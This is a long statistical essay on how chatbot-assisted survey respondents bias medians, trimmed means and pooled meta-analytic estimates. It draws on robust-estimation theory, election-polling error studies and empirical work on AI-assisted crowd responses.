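The *gross error sensitivity*, the "GES" in the title of the course notes, is the largest influence that any single value can have on an estimator. The notes prove that the median has the lowest gross error sensitivity in the class of estimators they consider, at √(π/2), or about 1.25. A single value's influence on the mean has no upper limit. Yet a value 1 standard deviation from the centre influences the median more than the mean, because every value above the centre has the same influence on the median, however distant it is.

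The approximation works best at low contamination rates. Loh reproduces a textbook's rule of thumb that it tends to be quite accurate up to a quarter of an estimator's breakdown point. The median's breakdown point is 50%, so a quarter of it is 12.5%. At 10% contamination, the approximation gives the median a bias of 0.125, close to the exact 0.14. The 10% trimmed mean is at its breakdown point at 10% contamination, and for a model rating 3 standard deviations away, the approximation gives 0.16, well below the actual 0.21.

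The reversal also depends on how much the model's ratings vary. If they centre 1 standard deviation above people's ratings and vary as much, some fall below people's centre and pull the median down. The biases are then 0.10 for the mean, 0.094 for the trimmed mean and 0.089 for the median, so the usual order returns but the differences are small. The median is more biased than the mean if the standard deviation of the model's ratings is less than about 0.8 times that of people's. This condition may often hold, because chatbots tend to give similar answers to everyone who asks, but a researcher can check it by asking the model repeatedly.

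A robust estimator has even less to remove when respondents merely adjust their ratings after consulting a model. Suppose 30% of respondents each move a third of the way toward a model rating 1 standard deviation above the centre, and that they would otherwise have answered like everyone else. The mean rises by 0.10, the trimmed mean by about 0.11 and the median by about 0.13. None of the adjusted ratings is an outlier in the ordinary sense, because each lies between the respondent's own view and the model's rating, which is itself a common answer.

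Trimming can make the bias larger on a yes-or-no item. On item A from the earlier sections, the "acceptable" share rises from 40% to 45% when one answer in ten comes from a model. With "acceptable" again counted as 1 and any other answer as 0, trimming 10% from each end removes 10 ones and 10 zeros from every 100 answers. The trimmed share is then 35 out of 80 (43.75%), compared with 30 out of 80 (37.5%) for clean data. Contamination therefore adds 6.25 points to the trimmed share, compared with 5 points to the ordinary share.

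### Ratings on a scale

The figures so far are for continuous ratings, but most surveys offer only a few categories. The median of whole-number ratings is normally a whole number, so contamination either leaves it unchanged or moves it by at least one category.

Let *c* be the median category among unaided people, and suppose that every rating from the model lies above *c*. The observed share of ratings at or below *c* is then (1 − ε)F(*c*), and the median stays at *c* or below as long as this share is at least one half, or

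F(c) ≥ 1 / (2(1 − ε))

At 10% contamination, the median stays at *c* only if at least 55.6% of unaided people answered *c* or lower. In general, if a share F(*c*) of them did, the median stays at *c* until the contamination rate passes 1 − 1/(2F(*c*)). If 60% of unaided people answered 3 or lower, the median remains 3 until the contamination rate passes 16.7%. If only 52% did, it moves to 4 once the rate passes 3.8%.

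For example, suppose that unaided people's ratings of an item from 1 to 7 are split 10%, 20%, 30%, 20%, 12%, 6% and 2%, and that the model always answers 6.

| Contamination rate | Mean | 10% trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.30 | 3.25 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 3.57 | 3.55 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 3.84 | 3.88 | 4 |

At a rate of 10%, the median is still correct, while the mean and the trimmed mean have each moved by more than a quarter of a point. At 20%, the median has moved by one point, and the agreement gap measured with it falls from 3 points to 2. The gap measured with the mean falls less, from 2.70 points to 2.16. The trimmed mean moves slightly further than the mean at both rates because the model's rating lies less than 2 standard deviations from people's average.

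On a single item with a clear majority at or below *c*, the median can remain at its baseline value. A researcher can't count on this across a questionnaire, where some items will have 60% of people at or below the median category and others 51%. If these margins vary haphazardly, the items on which the median jumps offset those on which it does not move, and the average bias is roughly what it would be on a continuous scale.

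The condition is also hard to check because the researcher sees only the contaminated share (1 − ε)F(*c*), not F(*c*). In the example, an observed share of 54% at or below 3 corresponds to 60% among unaided people if the contamination rate is 10%. An observed share of 48% might mean that the true median is 4, or that it is 3 and the contamination rate is 20%.

### Estimators that discard distant answers

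The median and the Huber estimator limit the influence of distant values but never reduce it to zero. *Redescending* estimators reduce it to zero. The most common, the Tukey estimator, gives values less influence once they are some way from the centre, and none beyond a cutoff, usually 4.685 standard deviations.

Klooster and Nielsen compared these estimators under one-sided contamination. In the simulations shown below, 80% of the values came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The other 20% were outliers, all placed either 1 or 3 standard deviations above the largest clean value. Each bias is an average over 100,000 samples of 400 values.

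| Estimator | Outliers 1 above the largest clean value | Outliers 3 above the largest clean value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.780 | 1.180 |
| Median | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| Huber, spread known | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| Huber, spread estimated | 0.501 | 0.501 |
| Tukey, spread known | 0.176 | 0.000 |
| Tukey, spread estimated | 0.505 | 0.087 |

The median's bias matched the worst-case formula, which gives 0.319 at this contamination rate. The bias was almost the same in samples of 25 and 100. Klooster and Nielsen prove that the median and the Huber estimator are *inconsistent* under this kind of contamination, meaning they do not approach the true centre however large the sample.

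Their proof that the Tukey estimator is consistent requires outliers that keep moving further away as the sample grows. The simulated outliers do this because they always lie beyond the largest clean value, which rises slowly with sample size.

The table shows how much the result depends on the outliers' distance from the centre. The mean's bias is the contamination rate times the outliers' average distance, so dividing the bias by the rate gives an average of about 3.9 standard deviations for the nearer outliers and 5.9 for the farther ones. The Tukey estimator's cutoff lies between these two distances, so it removed the farther outliers completely and the nearer ones only in part.

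In practice, researchers also have to estimate the spread of the clean values. Outliers inflate that estimate, which moves the cutoff outward. With the spread estimated and the nearer outliers present, the Tukey estimator was more biased than the median, and its bias was still 0.386 in samples of 6,400 values.

Model-written ratings do not become more extreme as a sample grows. If a chatbot rates an action 6 for the tenth respondent, it will probably also rate it 6 for the ten-thousandth. In the seven-point example above, the standard deviation of the unaided ratings is about 1.43, which puts the Tukey cutoff 6.7 points from the centre. Answers on the scale can be at most 6 points apart, so the estimator would discard nothing.

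In the earlier normal case, with 10% contamination and a known spread, the Tukey estimator has a calculated bias of about 0.12 when the model's rating is 1 standard deviation away, compared with 0.10 for the mean. At 3 standard deviations, its bias is about 0.17, which is smaller than the trimmed mean's but larger than the median's.

Klooster and Nielsen recommend *least trimmed squares*, which finds the subset of a chosen size whose values lie closest together and averages them. In the simulations above, its bias was 0.002 or less, even when it had to estimate the share of clean values. It too was designed for outliers more extreme than any clean value.

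In the normal case with 10% contamination, least trimmed squares set to keep 90% of the ratings has a bias of only about 0.01 if the model's rating is 3 standard deviations away. If the model's rating is 1 standard deviation away, the bias is about 0.17, the largest of any estimator considered here. At that distance, the model's identical ratings fall well inside the closest-packed 90%, so the procedure keeps all of them and discards genuine ratings from the two ends.

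In a simulation for *Weak Moment Methods for Statistical Inference with an Application to Robust Estimation*, Labouriau (2026) drew 90% of the values from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with many extreme values. The other 10%, the outliers, came from the same distribution shifted up by a fixed five units. For scale, half of the values in a distribution of this kind lie within one unit of its centre. Labouriau's estimator weights each value by a smooth curve that falls to zero far from the middle.

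With 5,000 values per sample, the biases were 0.15 for the median, 0.12 for the Huber estimator, 0.05 for the Tukey estimator and 0.04 for the best version of the new estimator. The redescending estimators had much less bias than the median, as expected when most of the contamination is well separated from the clean data. But none of the biases went to zero, and increasing the sample size from 500 to 5,000 reduced each by about 0.01 at most.

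Labouriau warns that very extreme contamination barely affects the new estimator, but that intermediate contamination still can. A chatbot's rating of 5 is intermediate contamination on an item where unaided people average 3.3 and many also answer 5.

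## Why pooling more panels does not remove a shared shift

A larger panel does not reduce the median's bias, and neither does pooling several panels that share the same bias. The median of several panels' results is barely affected when one panel goes badly wrong, as with the faulty file in the list of seven. But contamination from language models can shift many panels at once, always in the same direction.

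On item A, 40% of unaided people and 90% of the model's answers say "acceptable". Leaving sampling error aside, a panel *k* with contamination rate ε_k reports

p_k = 0.40 + 0.50ε_k

A contamination rate cannot fall below zero, so contamination cannot push any panel's result under 40%. Poor recruitment can make one panel's result too high and another's too low, and these errors may cancel when researchers pool the panels. Contamination errors could cancel only if respondents in different panels used models whose answers lean in opposite directions on the same item.

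### When the median across panels works

The panel with the highest contamination rate reports the highest share, the panel with the next highest rate reports the next highest share, and so on. The median result therefore comes from the panel with the median rate:

median of p_k = 0.40 + 0.50 × (median of ε_k)

For any item, the bias of the median is the model's pull, *g* − *f*, multiplied by the median contamination rate. To keep the bias on item A within one point, the median rate must be 0.02 or less. With an odd number of panels, more than half of them must have rates that low. The limit is higher for items on which the model's answers are closer to people's. If they differ by only 5 points, a median rate of 0.20 adds one point of bias.

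The next table applies this half-clean condition to two invented sets of five panels. The trimmed mean drops one panel at each end.

| Contamination rates | Panel results on item A (%) | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.60 | 40, 42.5, 45, 47.5, 70 | 49 | 45 | 45 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.84 | 40.5, 40.5, 40.5, 41, 82 | 48.9 | 40.7 | 40.5 |

With one very bad panel and four nearly clean ones, the median is half a point from the true value. When the rates rise steadily from 0 to 0.60 across the panels, the median is 5 points too high. The trimmed mean is also 5 points too high, because trimming removes the only clean panel.

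The mean is nearly the same in both rows because it depends on the average contamination rate, which is 0.18 in one and 0.178 in the other. *Sensitivity Analysis of Causal Treatment Effect Estimation for Clustered Observational Data* (2023) makes a similar point about pooled medical studies. In its example, either a bias factor of 0.17 in every study or biases that vary between studies but average 0.17 could explain away the pooled result.

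Geneticists use the same condition in Mendelian randomization, which uses inherited genetic variants to estimate effects such as that of cholesterol on heart disease. Each variant gives its own estimate, but a variant that affects the heart by some other route is invalid and gives a wrong estimate. In *Consistent Estimation in Mendelian Randomization with Some Invalid Instruments*, Bowden, Davey Smith and colleagues (2016) explain that the median of these estimates approaches the true effect in large samples as long as fewer than half the variants are invalid. They propose a weighted median, which gives precise estimates more influence and requires at least half the weight to come from valid variants.

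An ordinary median requires most panels to be clean, while a median weighted by panel size requires clean panels to hold most of the weight. These requirements can be very different. Suppose two clean panels have 3,000 respondents each, and three panels with a contamination rate of 0.15 have 1,000 each. The ordinary median on item A is 47.5%, but the weighted median is 40%, because the clean panels hold two thirds of the weight. If the three small panels are clean and the two large ones are contaminated, the two medians swap values. *Sensitivity Analyses for Robust Causal Inference from Mendelian Randomization Analyses* calls the two requirements subtly different assumptions and does not treat either as clearly more plausible. A survey panel's size shows how precise its result is, but not how many of its members use a chatbot.

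The median can be too high even when most panels are clean. Bowden and colleagues give an example with six valid estimates and four invalid ones that are all too large. The median of the ten is the average of the fifth and sixth smallest values, but without the invalid estimates it would be the average of the third and fourth.

On item A, suppose that three of five panels are clean and the other two are heavily contaminated. The contaminated panels give the two highest results, so the median is the highest of the three clean results. With 1,000 respondents per panel, sampling error alone puts the median about 1.3 points above 40% on average, and larger panels would reduce this bias. But if the clean panels also differ from one another for ordinary reasons, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the bias is about 2.9 points, and even very large panels would reduce it only to 2.5.

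Adding more panels does not remove the bias either. If three fifths of the panels are always clean, the bias settles at about 3.3 points as the researcher adds panels of 1,000 respondents. This follows from the formula for the median's worst-case bias within one panel, treating each panel as a respondent and using a contamination rate of 0.40.

Another estimator uses the largest group of panels that agree. *Evaluating the potential role of pleiotropy in Mendelian randomization studies* describes this mode-based approach, which can work even when most estimates are invalid, as long as the valid ones form the largest cluster. With contamination rates of 0, 0, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.30, the two clean panels agree at 40%, while the median is 42.5%. With rates of 0, 0, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, the three contaminated panels form the largest cluster, at 45%. The researcher must also decide how close two results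 have to be to count as agreeing, and that choice can change the answer.

### Why heterogeneity statistics give no warning

The *shared shift* is the part of the contamination bias common to all the pooled panels, and it equals the bias of the least contaminated panel. If five panels have contamination rates of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30, and report 45%, 46%, 47.5%, 50% and 55% on item A, the shared shift is 5 points. The median, the trimmed mean and every weighted average of these figures are at least 45%.

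The mean, the median and the trimmed mean are all translation-equivariant, so a shift shared by every panel moves the pooled estimate by the same amount. *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Meta-Analyses* (2017) notes that systematic bias in the pooled studies typically carries over into the pooled estimate.

Researchers who pool results normally check whether the panels disagree by more than chance would produce. *Cochran's Q* adds up the squared distances between each panel's result and the pooled result, giving more weight to precise panels. From it comes *I²*, the share of the variance between panels that is due to heterogeneity:

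I² = (Q − (K − 1)) / Q, or 0 if this is negative

K is the number of panels, and K − 1 is the average value of Q if the panels differed only by sampling error. Both statistics depend on the differences between panels, and a shift common to all panels does not change those differences.

The table below assumes 1,000 respondents in each panel and results exactly at their expected values.

| Contamination rates | I² | Error of the median on item A |
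|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.60 | 98.5% | 5 points |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.84 | 99.5% | 0.5 points |
| 0.10 in every panel | 0% | 5 points |

I² is highest where the median works best and zero where all five panels agree on the wrong figure. A researcher who relied on it would suspect data that the median handles well and miss the error that all the panels share.

When every panel has a rate of 0.10, the pooled estimate is 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43.6% to 46.4%. The true value of 40% is 7 standard errors away. With 20 such panels, the interval narrows to between 44.3% and 45.7%, and the true value is 14 standard errors away.

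I² is also a rough measure of heterogeneity when there are few studies. von Hippel (2015), in *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses*, calculated its average error. With seven studies, I² is on average 12 percentage points too high when there is no true heterogeneity, and it can be 28 points too low when heterogeneity accounts for 80% of the variance. A low I² from a handful of panels is therefore weak evidence even that the panels agree.

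### What random-effects models estimate

A random-effects average estimates the centre of the panels' true values, which medical researchers call true effects. *The PRISMA Statement for Reporting Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses* describes the studies in such a model as a random sample from a larger population of studies. In the standard version, which Panagiotopoulou, Evrenoglou and colleagues (2025) give in *Meta-analysis models relaxing the random-effects normality assumption*, the studies' true effects follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ².

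For contaminated panels, the "true effect" of a panel is the share it would report with unlimited respondents, including the assisted ones. If the panels differ only in contamination, then

μ = f + (g − f) × (average of ε)

τ² = (g − f)² × (variance of ε)

The model estimates μ correctly, but μ is the average of what panels report, not the human baseline *f*. Adding panels brings the estimate closer to μ. On item A, an average rate of 0.18 across the population of panels would put μ at 49%.

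Uneven contamination at least widens the random-effects interval. With contamination rates of 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.60, the usual 95% interval runs from about 38% to 60%, which includes 40% but is too wide to be much use. When all five panels have a rate of 0.10, the estimated τ² is zero and the interval runs only from 43.6% to 46.4%.

Statisticians have proposed many alternatives to the normal distribution for collections with outlying studies. Panagiotopoulou and colleagues found 24 such alternatives in 27 articles and compared 15 models in a simulation with 22 scenarios. The models differed little in bias but more in how often their intervals contained the true mean. That true mean was μ, the mean of the studies' effects, so the simulation tested how well the models estimate μ. Choosing a different distribution for the effects does not make μ equal to *f*.

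One alternative replaces the normal distribution with a *t* distribution, which has heavier tails and so expects an occasional extreme study. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A novel robust meta-analysis model using the t distribution*, show how such a model reduces the influence of distant studies. In a *t* model, each study's weight is multiplied by

(ν + 1) / (ν + d²)

Here *d* is the study's distance from the pooled centre in standard deviations, and ν, the degrees of freedom, controls how heavy the tails are. With ν = 4, a study at the centre gets a factor of 1.25 and a study 6 standard deviations away gets 0.125, a tenth as much.

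Suppose one panel is clean and four have a contamination rate of 0.20. On item A, the clean panel reports 40% and the others report 50%. With 1,000 respondents per panel, the clean panel lies more than 6 standard deviations from the rest, and the pooled estimate with ν = 4 is 49.8%. The median and the trimmed mean are both 50%. The plain mean, at 48%, is closest to the truth because it gives the clean panel a full fifth of the weight.

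Other models treat outlying studies as a separate class. In Beath's version, as described by Panagiotopoulou and colleagues, ordinary and outlying studies have the same mean, but the outlying ones have a larger variance and therefore less weight. Using the same mean assumes that outliers scatter evenly around the true centre, which is the symmetry assumption again. Gumedze and Jackson (2011), in *A random effects variance shift model for detecting and accommodating outliers*, likewise give less weight to studies that do not appear representative of the rest. If most panels are contaminated, the clean panels are the unrepresentative ones and would get less weight.

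Bowden and colleagues suggest a similar penalty for the weighted median. The penalty sharply reduces the weight of any estimate improbably far from the weighted average of all the estimates. It makes the result worse for the panels with rates of 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.60. The most contaminated panel raises the weighted average to about 49.7%, and the panel with a rate of 0.15 is nearest to that average. That panel keeps its full weight, while the clean panel loses almost all of its weight. The penalised median is about 47.4%, compared with 45% for the ordinary median.

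With few panels, it may be unclear which ones are outliers. Wang and colleagues applied five robust models to 17 studies of mortality after hip fracture. Two models based on the *t* distribution flagged one study as an outlier, a mixture model flagged that study and another, and the other two models flagged none. *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* notes that, in general, the data rarely determine a complicated distribution of effects.

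Mixture models whose classes have different means are more promising, because they can show that the panels fall into groups. Panagiotopoulou and colleagues recommend looking for what distinguishes these groups. If two panels cluster at 40% and three at 50%, a researcher who knows that the language model's figure is 90% has reason to suspect the cluster at 50%. Without that information, the same cluster looks more trustworthy because it is larger.

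### Shared error in election polls

Election polls provide a rare test of whether pooling independent samples removes their errors, because many firms poll the same election and the result shows how far off they were. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018) compared the split between the two main parties in 4,221 American polls with the vote. The polls came from the last three weeks of 608 state-level races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. The typical (root mean square) error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what the reported margins of error implied.

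Across all the races, the errors centred on zero, favouring neither party overall. Each poll could have been noisy but unbiased, or the polls in each race could have shared an error that favoured Republicans in some races and Democrats in others. Averaging the polls within each race distinguishes these explanations, because it shrinks independent noise but not a shared error. The researchers simulated unbiased polls of the same sizes and found that the real averages missed the results by much more than the simulated ones, even when they doubled the variance of the simulated polls.

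They then fitted a statistical model that gave each race its own bias, common to all its polls, along with extra variance for individual polls. The average size of the shared bias was 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races. As a check, they ran the model on simulated polls with no bias, and it estimated a shared bias of only about 0.2 points.

An error of that size limits how much pooling can help. Suppose polls share an error of 2 points and each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points, which are round figures close to those for the Senate. A single poll then has a typical error of 3.6 points, an average of 10 polls has 2.2, and an average of 100 polls still has 2.0. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025) also warns forecasters that errors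 correlated across pollsters often remain after aggregation.

Part of this apparent bias may have been voters changing their minds. Tierney and Volfovsky (2022), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, allowed opinion to drift more freely before each election and concluded that earlier estimates of bias were too extreme by about 10% for presidential races and 25% for Senate races. Most of the shared error remained, and they estimated that polls overstated Democratic support by about 2 points in the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections.

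*Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), covers 60 national presidential poll results that 36 firms published in the last two weeks before the election. It measures error on the margin between the candidates, which changes by about two points when one candidate's share changes by one. The average error was 2.6 points when direction is ignored and 2.5 points toward the Democrats when it is counted. The two figures could be this close only if nearly every poll missed in the same direction.

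Polls in the swing states agreed with one another unusually well. The standard deviation between polls of the same state fell from 3.3 points in 2020 to 2.3 points, but the polls still overstated the Democratic margin by 2.0 points on average. Some observers suspected firms of adjusting their figures to match their competitors'. AAPOR tested this by checking whether each poll was closer to the polls published just before it than to those published just after, and found no such pattern. More likely, the firms had adopted similar methods.

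AAPOR also reweighted the raw data that some pollsters had shared, using the same demographic targets for each sample. This cut the standard deviation between the samples from 7.6 to 4.0 points, but the average error toward the Democrats fell less, from 8.6 to 5.5 points. Similar corrections can therefore increase agreement more than accuracy, so a researcher who saw only the spread would have overestimated the improvement.

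Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that pollsters share these errors because they miss the same hard-to-reach groups and make similar guesses about who will vote. These causes have little to do with language models, so the size of the polling error doesn't predict the size of a shared shift from contamination. In both cases, though, separate firms with separate samples can share an error, and their agreement does not reveal it.

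### Whether varied recruitment solves the problem

Pooling panels that recruit in different ways, such as by post, by telephone and through online advertisements, can offset flaws that come from recruitment. For example, an online panel may attract too many graduates and a telephone panel too many retired people, and pooling can balance the two. But the panels can still share a shift caused by chatbot use, because people recruited by post can open a chatbot as easily as people recruited through an advertisement, if both answer on their own devices.

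Election polls give limited support to the objection. In 2024, firms drew samples from voter files, opt-in panels and address lists, and interviewed people in several ways, but AAPOR found that most of these choices had little relationship to the size of the error. Selb, Chen and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Bias and Variance in Multiparty Election Polls*, using 5,240 German national polls from 1994 to 2021. They found an average bias of about 1.5 points per party and little evidence that it depended on the firm or its interview method. They attributed the common error to problems shared across the industry.

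Varied recruitment helps against contamination only if it makes contamination rates differ between panels and leaves some panels clean. Whether rates differ that much between platforms is an empirical question. Even if they do, and each new panel is either clean or heavily contaminated independently of the others, the median is reliable only if most panels are clean.

| Chance that a panel is clean | Clean majority among 5 panels | Clean majority among 25 panels |
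|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

Adding panels makes a wrong median less likely if most of the available panels are clean, and more likely if most are contaminated. It is also generous to assume that panels are contaminated independently, since a new browser with a built-in chatbot could raise contamination rates in every online panel at once.

A researcher could instead add panels in which someone watches participants answer. Starting from contamination rates of 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.60, adding two clean panels lowers the median on item A from 45% to 42.5%. Adding four, so that five of the nine panels are clean, lowers it to 40%. But a researcher who knew that the original panel with a rate of 0 was clean could have used its 40% from the start, with a wider margin of error. Known differences in contamination between panels can also help a researcher estimate what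 a completely clean panel would report, but the median does not use them.

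## Whether assisted respondents' answers move toward the model

The calculations so far assume that using a language model moves respondents' answers toward the model's own. To test this on one item, a researcher needs answers from unaided people, the model, and assisted respondents. Few studies have all three. Many compare people with models, which shows how far apart their answers are but not whether assisted respondents move toward the model. Others compare assisted respondents with everyone else, which can reveal a difference but not whether it is in the model's direction. The evidence is strongest for written text and weakest for closed opinion questions, which offer a fixed set of options and account for most of the agreement gaps discussed so far.

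### Written answers

In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) compared model-generated text with answers that people wrote for three studies before ChatGPT came out. The models' answers were more uniform and more positive, particularly when describing social groups in reply to sensitive questions. In *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, Zulkey (2024) adds that the models wrote in neutral, abstract terms, while people used more concrete and emotional language, some of it dehumanising when describing Black Americans, Democrats or Republicans.

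This comparison measures the pull toward the model, but the researchers generated the model text themselves, so it doesn't show what people submit after consulting a chatbot. The same team also surveyed about 800 people on Prolific, a recruitment platform used mainly by academics. Those who had used a model to answer open-ended questions most often said they did so because they needed help expressing their thoughts. Xu distinguishes using a model to sharpen an opinion from borrowing its summary of what other people think, and is more worried by the second.

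Polishing can still move a result toward the model if researchers score the text for tone. Suppose they rate hostility toward a political party from 0 to 10. A respondent drafts an insult that would score 8, and a chatbot turns it into a polite objection that scores 4, even though the respondent's opinion hasn't changed.

Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, generated several kinds of assisted text from three surveys that predate widespread use of language models. Answers that a model wrote from the question alone were about twice as long as people's. When a model revised a person's answer, the length and content stayed the same because the instructions required it. The researchers also had agents imitate particular respondents throughout a survey, but the agents still answered differently from people. In a survey of PhD students,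 the agents' answers varied half as much in length as people's. In a survey on mental health at work, the agents filled in 10 text fields where people filled in 2.

Two studies looked at text from actual respondents. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) found that crowd workers who used models to summarise texts produced high-quality summaries that were similar to one another. One would expect this similarity if people copied a model, but it doesn't by itself show that the answers match what the model would say.

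Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, come closer to testing this. They surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, in five conditions:

| Condition | Platform | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute survey | Prolific | 50 |
| Five-minute survey | Mechanical Turk | 49 |
| Ten-minute survey | Prolific | 50 |
| Five-minute survey with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 |
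| Five-minute survey with copying and pasting disabled | Mechanical Turk | 51 |

The researchers inferred that participants had used a model if they copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted at least as many times as there were open-ended questions, or said they had used AI. Only passages of at least ten words counted as copied or pasted. Outside the condition without copying and pasting, 46 of 199 participants met at least one of these criteria.

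Participants answered the question, "If you could have dinner with anyone, who would it be?" Of the 46 flagged participants, 16 chose a scientist or technologist, compared with 1 of the other 153. Six chose Alan Turing and five Leonardo da Vinci. When Xu and Malkin put the question to chatbots, ChatGPT often suggested Leonardo, Gemini suggested Ada Lovelace and Grok suggested Elon Musk. Performers such as Taylor Swift made up 19% of the unflagged answers and 2% of the flagged ones. If a researcher used all 199 answers as a human baseline, the share choosing a scientist or technologist would be 8.5%, compared with 0.7% among unflagged participants.

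The dinner question asks for a personal preference, and the flagged answers moved toward names that chatbots give. This evidence is limited because the researchers questioned the chatbots only informally and settled on their criteria after reading the responses. Answers that sounded like a chatbot's may therefore have influenced which behaviour they treated as suspicious.

Asked how drone operators should handle personal data, flagged participants wrote a median of 31 words covering four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the rest. The flagged answers were also more similar to one another in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.54 against 0.35, where 1 means identical. Only 11% of flagged participants asked for their data to be deleted, compared with 30% of the others. Xu and Malkin did not measure how chatbots answer this question, so it is unclear whether the difference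 in deletion requests is a shift toward the model's answers.

There is good evidence that assisted respondents' written answers move toward the model in length and uniformity, and some evidence that they do so in content. It is plausible that the opinions people express also shift, but this probably depends on how many respondents take an answer from the model instead of using it to polish their own.

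### Tasks with right answers

If a question has a right answer that the model usually gives, copying the model raises a person's score. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, recorded keystrokes from 928 participants in three studies on Prolific. Their software flagged anyone who pasted text or typed far fewer characters than their response contained, and the researchers checked each case by hand. About 9% submitted answers consistent with AI assistance or other outside help. These participants outscored the rest by up to 1.5 standard deviations.

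A difference that large would raise the average human score by about 0.14 standard deviations (0.09 × 1.5), which would narrow the gap between people and the model if the model scores higher. Part of the difference could reflect ability, since participants were not randomly assigned to use a chatbot, and some may have copied from a website instead. Questions that models get wrong would help to settle this, because participants who relied on a model should repeat its particular mistakes, while abler participants should not.

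Asher and colleagues also simulated how undetected assistance affects an experiment. The observed treatment effect fell by 10%, and the number of participants needed to detect it rose by up to 30%. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, report that the effect falls from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations when 10% of participants use AI.

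The contamination model predicts that fall if assisted participants don't react to the treatment. Their answers are then the same on average in both groups, so the difference between the groups shrinks to 1 − 0.10, or 90%, of its true size. This happens whatever the assisted answers are, even if they are random, so a weaker treatment effect is not evidence that answers have moved toward the language model.

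Participants who use a chatbot for one task may not use it for the next. In Asher and colleagues' data, the flagged participants answered questionnaire scales less consistently than others. Each scale measures one trait with several related statements, so a participant or chatbot that reads them carefully should give consistent answers. The lower consistency suggests that some of these participants used a chatbot for the demanding tasks and clicked carelessly through the scales themselves.

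Xu and Malkin found something similar on a multiple-choice comprehension check. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly, but only 67.4% of flagged participants did, compared with 90.9% of the others. The question had four options, so someone clicking at random would be right a quarter of the time. If the flagged participants who read the question did as well as the unflagged ones, about 36% of the flagged group must have clicked at random. If the rest had all copied a chatbot's correct answer instead, the share clicking at random would be about 43%.

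There is good evidence that assisted respondents' answers move toward the model's on tasks they actually hand to a model that outperforms them. A participant flagged for chatbot use may still do worse on other questions than an unaided person would, even when a chatbot could have answered those questions correctly.

### Labels chosen with a model's suggestions in view

The most direct test of inflated agreement is the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, in which crowdworkers labelled conversations about health and vaccines either alone or with a model's suggestions. The researchers controlled who saw the suggestions and knew what those suggestions were, so they had the unaided labels, the model's labels and the assisted labels.

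GPT-4's suggestions appeared as a plain list, as a list described as coming from AI, or as labels already highlighted on the screen. Without suggestions, 40% of GPT-4's labels were chosen by a majority of the five annotators. With suggestions, that share rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the display. The share chosen by all five rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the increase.

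GPT-4's F1 score also rose on 19 of the 20 labels and stayed the same on the other. Unlike this kind of overlap, which could rise simply because annotators applied more labels of every sort, F1 falls when people choose labels that the model did not. When Llama supplied the suggestions instead, its F1 score rose on all 20 labels, and the average went from 0.44 to 0.79.

The increase was also larger where people and the model had disagreed more. On labels where GPT-4 had scored below 0.5 against unaided annotators, its score rose by an average of 0.38, versus 0.24 on the rest. Suggestions that removed a fixed share of the disagreement on each label, as in the contamination model, would produce a similar pattern.

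These changes affect what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. Unaided annotators found people basing vaccine decisions on data in 4 of the 200 excerpts, which made it the rarest personal motivation. Annotators given GPT-4's suggestions in a plain list found it in 19, and it tied for second most common.

Ordinary quality checks would not have caught the problem. Annotators who saw suggestions failed questions about the task no more often than those who worked alone. They took longer on each excerpt, although they spent part of the extra time rating the suggestions, and they felt more confident in their answers. They also agreed with one another more. Researchers normally take agreement as a sign of reliable labels, but people can also agree because they have all moved in the same direction, as in panels that share a shift.

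The experiment shows that the annotators' labels moved toward the model's. But the annotators were deciding which themes a passage contained, not reporting their own beliefs. People may defer to a model about whether a speaker is describing distrust of vaccines and still keep their own view on whether an action is wrong. In the donation experiment described earlier, participants praised the model's advice but did not give more money.

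### Closed opinion questions

Sehgal and colleagues matched people's donated ChatGPT histories to their records on Prolific and identified 7,100 submissions in which ChatGPT had supplied an answer or a substantial part of one. In 52.6% of these, it had helped with a choice, a rating or some other bounded answer, and in 55.1% it had supplied content for an attitude, preference or other subjective answer. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, instead describe assistance as typically occurring on open-ended questions rather than closed ones. One of these researchers works for Prolific, and another has advised the company.

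These two groups overlap to an unknown extent. At least 7.7% of the submissions must belong to both, but even in those, the rating and the opinion could have been separate questions. The researchers also could not check whether people entered what ChatGPT suggested. In 40% of the assisted submissions, people had only one exchange with ChatGPT, so many seem to have asked about a particular question and answered the others alone.

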